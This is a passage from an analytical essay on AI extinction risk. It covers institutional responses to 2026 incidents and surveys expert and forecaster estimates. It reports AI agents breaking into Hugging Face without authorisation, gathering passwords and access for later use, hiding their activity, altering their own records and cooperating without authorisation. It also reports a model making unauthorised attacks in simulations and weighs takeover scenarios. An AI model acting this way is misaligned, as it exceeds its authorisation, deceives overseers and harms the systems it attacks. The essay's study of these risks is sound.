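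That tool belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the only new element was that the victim, not the attacker, had AI, and that the other steps needed none. The FBI had blamed the same North Korean group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, so the group could already carry out enormous thefts.

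Outsiders can't tell how much AI contributed, because they don't know whether the thieves could have got in by another route. On Segal's account, the theft is weak evidence that AI makes attackers more capable, and better evidence that a company which gives an AI tool access to valuable systems also gives its attackers something new to take over. That would still count against safeguards, since companies are adopting such tools quickly and for commercial reasons. A mathematical proof about Binance's software would not have stopped anyone from being fooled in a job interview.

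### How long institutions took to respond

Ogburn measured the lag in compensation laws in decades, but the first responses to AI agents can already be measured in months. Times in the table run from 11 July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some of these responses also had other causes, and officials had probably begun work on the earliest before the break-in.

| Response | Date | Months after the break-in | Status |
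|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework for testing models' hacking abilities | By 4 August | 0.8 | Voluntary |
| White House Accord signed | 29 September | 2.6 | Voluntary |
| AISI resumes most of its paused testing | About 1 October | 2.7 | AISI's own decision |
| Anthropic gives METR staff employee-like access | 15 October | 3.2 | Voluntary |
| OpenAI announces four embedded assessors | Mid-November | 4.2 | Voluntary |
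| Internal safety teams and outside auditors at six companies | Due 31 December | 5.7 | Voluntary |
| Minimum standards for internal controls | Due 31 January 2027 | 6.7 | Voluntary |

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident and said it would resume them only after tightening internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidering test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the first phase of this work was complete and most testing could resume. For about two months, a government's main source of knowledge about dangerous capabilities had been operating only in part. On 23 October AISI published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

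OpenAI also paused part of its training. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale, and it says the pause came at significant cost. This is a counterexample to A. Nobody's claim that no competitor can risk waiting. The wait was short, though, as AISI was reporting on the more capable GPT-6 Astra by September. That model made unauthorised attacks in simulations, so the company's response had not made its next model better behaved in every respect.

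Outside assessors now work inside two of the leading companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Assessors with this access could notice problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to announce, which would make the public record of incidents less selective. But the companies chose the assessors and set the terms, and could presumably end the arrangements.

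The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies. It is a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the title doesn't imply that the accord is specifically about systems far beyond human ability. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

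Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, notes that the earlier framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, explain that AISI's access to new models is voluntary too, because AISI has no legal power to demand it. In September the White House asked leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. The companies had shown no sign of wanting to end the arrangement, but a third party could still interrupt it. The US Senate is considering the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to build AI that people can slow, pause or turn off.

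These responses were quick by historical standards. The price of synthetic DNA halved about eight times between the first synthetic virus and a firm American rule on screening. Between the break-in at Hugging Face and the deadline for minimum standards, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete will have doubled about 1 to 1.5 times, if AISI's trends continue. But the two periods aren't directly comparable, because signing a voluntary accord is much easier than passing a rule that a government will enforce. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, especially as dangers now appear while companies are still developing their models. AISI wants to help the industry agree on better practices rather than impose them.

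### What small failures can teach

None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone, and none came close to causing extinction. But they are relevant to the claim that people would get no smaller disaster to learn from first, which is one of the claims needed to make extinction nearly inevitable. People have now had several warnings, and developers, governments and evaluators changed what they were doing within weeks or months. Amodei called for a slowdown two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

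The value of these lessons depends on whether a catastrophe would be a larger version of the same failures. Millar thinks it would be. He argues that disasters usually happen when small faults combine, so fixing today's tractable faults is the best way to prevent large failures. He also complains that attention to extinction has distracted governments from harms that are already occurring. The July incidents give his first point some support, since the agents' persistence, concealment and unauthorised cooperation would make a more powerful system dangerous. Developers can study these behaviours and train against them now.

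MIRI would reply that none of these incidents was the first critical try. In July people had advantages they might not have during that try. OpenAI could shut down its agents as soon as it understood what they were doing, AISI could stop all its runs within an hour, and a volunteer reviewing code could defeat an agent by saying no. A superintelligence that waited until nobody could switch it off would remove all these advantages at once. Recovering from failures with these advantages is therefore weak evidence about what would happen without them.

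The numbers are also too small to be very reassuring. Even if AISI's 19 actions were independent attempts and none did serious harm, the chance of serious harm per attempt could still be as high as about 15 percent. Because most of the actions came from one connected series of events, the actual upper limit is higher.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the people who investigated the attack for METR calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. A more capable group of agents might conceal its activity for longer or do irreversible damage before anyone noticed. But warnings could also become more frequent, because companies now monitor more of what their agents do and outside assessors have begun to look. Which happens depends on whether detection improves faster than the agents' ability to hide, and the evidence on that is mixed. GPT-6 Astra was barely better than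 its predecessor at evading detection in Irregular's tests, but the agents in July were already trying to alter their own records.

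## What experts and forecasters expect

Experts who know about the same incidents give very different probabilities of human extinction from AI. There are no past cases from which to calculate the figure, so every published probability is a judgement. Researchers have collected these judgements in surveys and forecasting tournaments, and in 2026 several people who build or test AI systems announced their own.

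### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Its methods *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that the median respondent in 2016 saw a 5 percent chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would have an "extremely bad" effect, such as human extinction.

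The 2023 round was about four times as large as the one before. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues, 15 percent of those they contacted. Different random groups answered different questions about extinction:

| What respondents estimated the chance of | Answers | Median | Mean |
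|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An extremely bad long-run effect (e.g. human extinction), assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

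The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. But only about one respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad effect at 25 percent or more, so even fewer must have thought it nearly certain. Three of the questions also cover outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses power, so the chance of extinction alone would be lower.

The answers depended on the wording of the question. People gave a higher probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI advances in general, which is inconsistent because the first is only one way the second could happen. A gap this large between the means would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed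 by a factor of nearly a million, with much lower figures from those who first saw the odds of some other unlikely events.

These results are now out of date. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked about 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, and the median respondent thought only one of them, taking actions to attain power, was less likely than not. Less than three years later, some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were collecting passwords and access for later use, which arguably counts as taking such actions.

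Later studies have looked more at why experts disagree. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Low estimates may therefore come partly from people who have never considered the main argument. But people who find the argument convincing may also be more likely to go on to learn its vocabulary.

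Researchers also disagree about AI that improves itself. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the 25 leading researchers interviewed were divided over the risks and timing of such self-improvement and over whether it is possible.

Opinion about the pace of development may have shifted toward slowing down. In the 2023 survey, 35 percent of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38 percent said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differed, so the two surveys can't measure how many people changed their minds. Support for a slowdown also doesn't imply a belief that extinction is likely,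 since someone can favour one because of a 5 percent risk.

### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought AI specialists and other experts together with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. They worked in teams from June to October and could win money for accurate forecasts. The organisers hoped the two groups would persuade each other, but their views didn't converge, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

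The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median expert put it at 3 percent. FRI defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so these estimates exclude outcomes in which more people survive but are powerless. Both groups thought AI was several times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, with median estimates of about 2 percent for superforecasters and 12 percent for experts.

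FRI then ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1 percent, and the concerned group put it at about 20 percent. Weeks of discussion barely changed either group's estimate. But when both groups considered the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, including a collapse in population or well-being, the sceptics' estimate was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI might do great harm.

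A more recent forecast is close to the tournament experts' estimate. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

### The estimates of 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September led other insiders to state their own estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent (Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, without giving a date, and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians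 obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance of extinction within three years at 70 percent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, but he doesn't say when the deaths would come. He says the estimate isn't precise and bases it on how many basic questions about AI safety remain open. He argues for a pause because he doesn't expect those answers until it is too late.

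Paul Christiano has warned about humans losing control of AI rather than about extinction. In September, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted him on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. In November, he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He gave no probability on either occasion.

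At the extremes, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers it practically zero. The table lists these figures with older ones, including the part of Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk that he attributes to AI.

| Who | Chance | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
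| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | Existential catastrophe from AI | No date |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction | 2100 |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | About 3% | Extinction or near-extinction | 2100 |
| Experts in FRI's tournament, 2022 | 3% | Extinction | 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe | Within a century |
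| Neel Nanda, 2026 | At least 10% | Extinction | No date |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Above 10% | Death of all humans | Within ten years |
| Irving, 2026 | About 50% | Death of all humans | No date |
| Marcus Williams, 2026 | 70%, without regulation or a slowdown | Extinction | Within three years |
| MIRI's leaders, 2025 | Above 90%, unless governments act soon | Extinction | No date |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | Existential catastrophe | No date |
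| Paul Christiano, 2026 | "High risk" | AI takeover | Within three years |

Only two estimates in the table are above 90 percent. MIRI's is conditional, and Yampolskiy's includes outcomes in which people survive. Most of the people in the table who call for a slowdown think extinction is avoidable, and several think survival is more likely than not.

Estimates that look far apart can also be compatible. Suppose someone sees a 40 percent chance of an AI takeover within three years and a 25 percent chance that a takeover would kill everyone. They could agree with Christiano that the risk of takeover is high and still put the risk of extinction at 10 percent.

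Other estimates are hard to compare because they cover different periods. Hubinger's 10 percent is about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, but his covers ten years and theirs covered 78. Spread evenly, his comes to roughly 1 percent a year and theirs to 0.005 percent, which makes his more than 200 times as high. But an even spread suits a danger that builds up slowly. If nearly all the danger comes when people first build superintelligence, and that happens within ten years, the risk by 2036 is almost the same as the risk by 2100.

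Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* quotes Artem Dinaburg of the computer security company Trail of Bits, who says the summer's incidents "have generally been security incidents". He thinks better security practice may be a more attainable place to start, though he won't predict the future and accepts that alignment looks much harder than his own field. But Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne warns that thousands of agents working together will eventually find a way through defences that engineers designed to stop people.

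Neither of them contradicts Hubinger. Dinaburg describes break-ins that have already happened, while Hubinger forecasts what more capable systems will do over a decade. If weak passwords and badly isolated networks let today's agents out, tighter security would stop similar agents, but that wouldn't show what a superintelligence could do.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

Extinction forecasts can't be checked yet, but forecasts of AI progress by the same kinds of people can. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares such forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

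Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a standing panel that FRI set up after the tournament. Todd joined it in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

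Forecasts in FRI's tournament failed in a similar way. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

This is a good reason to trust the superforecasters less on AI, but doing so doesn't raise the estimated risk of extinction much. Suppose someone trusted the two groups equally at first, which gives a blended estimate of 1.7 percent, and then reweighted them based on their Olympiad forecasts. The experts would get 79 percent of the weight, and the blended estimate would rise to 2.4 percent. This method couldn't raise it above 3 percent, because the experts' own estimate was no higher.

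The chance of extinction from superintelligence by 2100 is the chance that it arrives by then multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if it does. Forecasters who underestimate AI progress will set the first number too low. If the superforecasters had put the chance of arrival at 50 percent, raising it to 100 percent would only double their extinction estimate, from 0.38 to 0.76 percent. If they had put it at 10 percent, the same correction would raise their estimate to 3.8 percent. To reach Irving's 50 percent, one would also have to believe that they greatly underestimated the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if it arrived.

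Forecasters who underestimated the speed of AI progress may also have underestimated the danger, because a system that arrives sooner leaves less time for safety research and law, which makes it more dangerous. But they may have underestimated safeguards too. Forecasters who didn't expect AI to master mathematics so soon presumably didn't expect it to write security proofs for 123 software libraries either. Todd's comparison concentrates on capabilities and revenue, so it can't show which error was larger.

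Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. They were wrong about what AI could do, but their success on the economy matters too, because forecasts of extinction concern AI's effects on the world rather than its test scores. However, a hostile superintelligence wouldn't have to wait for companies to adopt it.

The misses are also less independent than they look. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. It did, and that one fact made forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue too low. Counting them as separate failures makes the superforecasters look worse than the evidence justifies.

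### Selection and incentives

Survey results can depend greatly on who becomes an expert and which experts respond. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their mean estimate was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers in the 2023 survey. The slightly different wording and the gap of more than two years may explain some of the difference, but people who attend an event about extinction are also likely to be worried about it already.

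A weaker form of this effect could distort surveys of researchers. Suppose that out of 1,000 researchers, 100 think the risk is 50 percent and 900 think it is 2 percent. The true mean is 6.8 percent. If half of the more worried group reply to a survey but only a tenth of the others do, the response rate is 14 percent, close to that of the 2023 survey, and the mean of the replies is 19 percent. The median stays at 2 percent, which is a reason to prefer medians here. Selection can also lower the estimates, because people who think AI is likely to kill everyone may refuse to work on it, or leave, as Coxon did.

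People also have incentives both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down. A company can benefit if people believe its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, and a safety charity may raise more money when people are afraid. Employees who own shares in an AI company have reason to play down the danger, while security companies sell the kind of protection that their experts recommend. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces posts in which Coxon denied that the fears were "a marketing stunt" and said that senior people tone them down for the press. Hubinger's warning was awkward for his employer, which is some evidence that he means it. But he could still be wrong, and his colleagues may share his assumptions.

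Many members of the public also fear extinction from AI. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 percent answered "somewhat" or "very" likely (SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026)). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports similar concern in another poll in September 2026. These polls show how many people are worried, but "somewhat likely" could mean 10 percent to one person and 60 percent to another. In Todd's comparison, the public underestimated AI progress as badly as the superforecasters did but was far more worried about extinction, so people who underestimate progress don't reliably underestimate danger.

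Expert estimates are useful evidence of how far informed people disagree, and anyone who thinks extinction from AI is nearly certain has to explain why so many experts are wrong. But the estimates are judgments rather than measured frequencies, and no one can check them against a record of outcomes. With weather forecasts, anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days given a 10 percent chance of rain. Averaging a thousand estimates of extinction doesn't help if they all rest on the same mistake.

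Humanity's continued survival would be evidence against some of the estimates. Suppose someone today gives equal weight to Williams's 70 percent and to an estimate of 3 percent over the same three years. If governments and companies neither regulate AI nor slow it down, and humanity is still here in September 2029, that person should cut the weight on Williams's figure from 50 to 24 percent. Irving's 50 percent has no deadline, so survival would count against it much more slowly.
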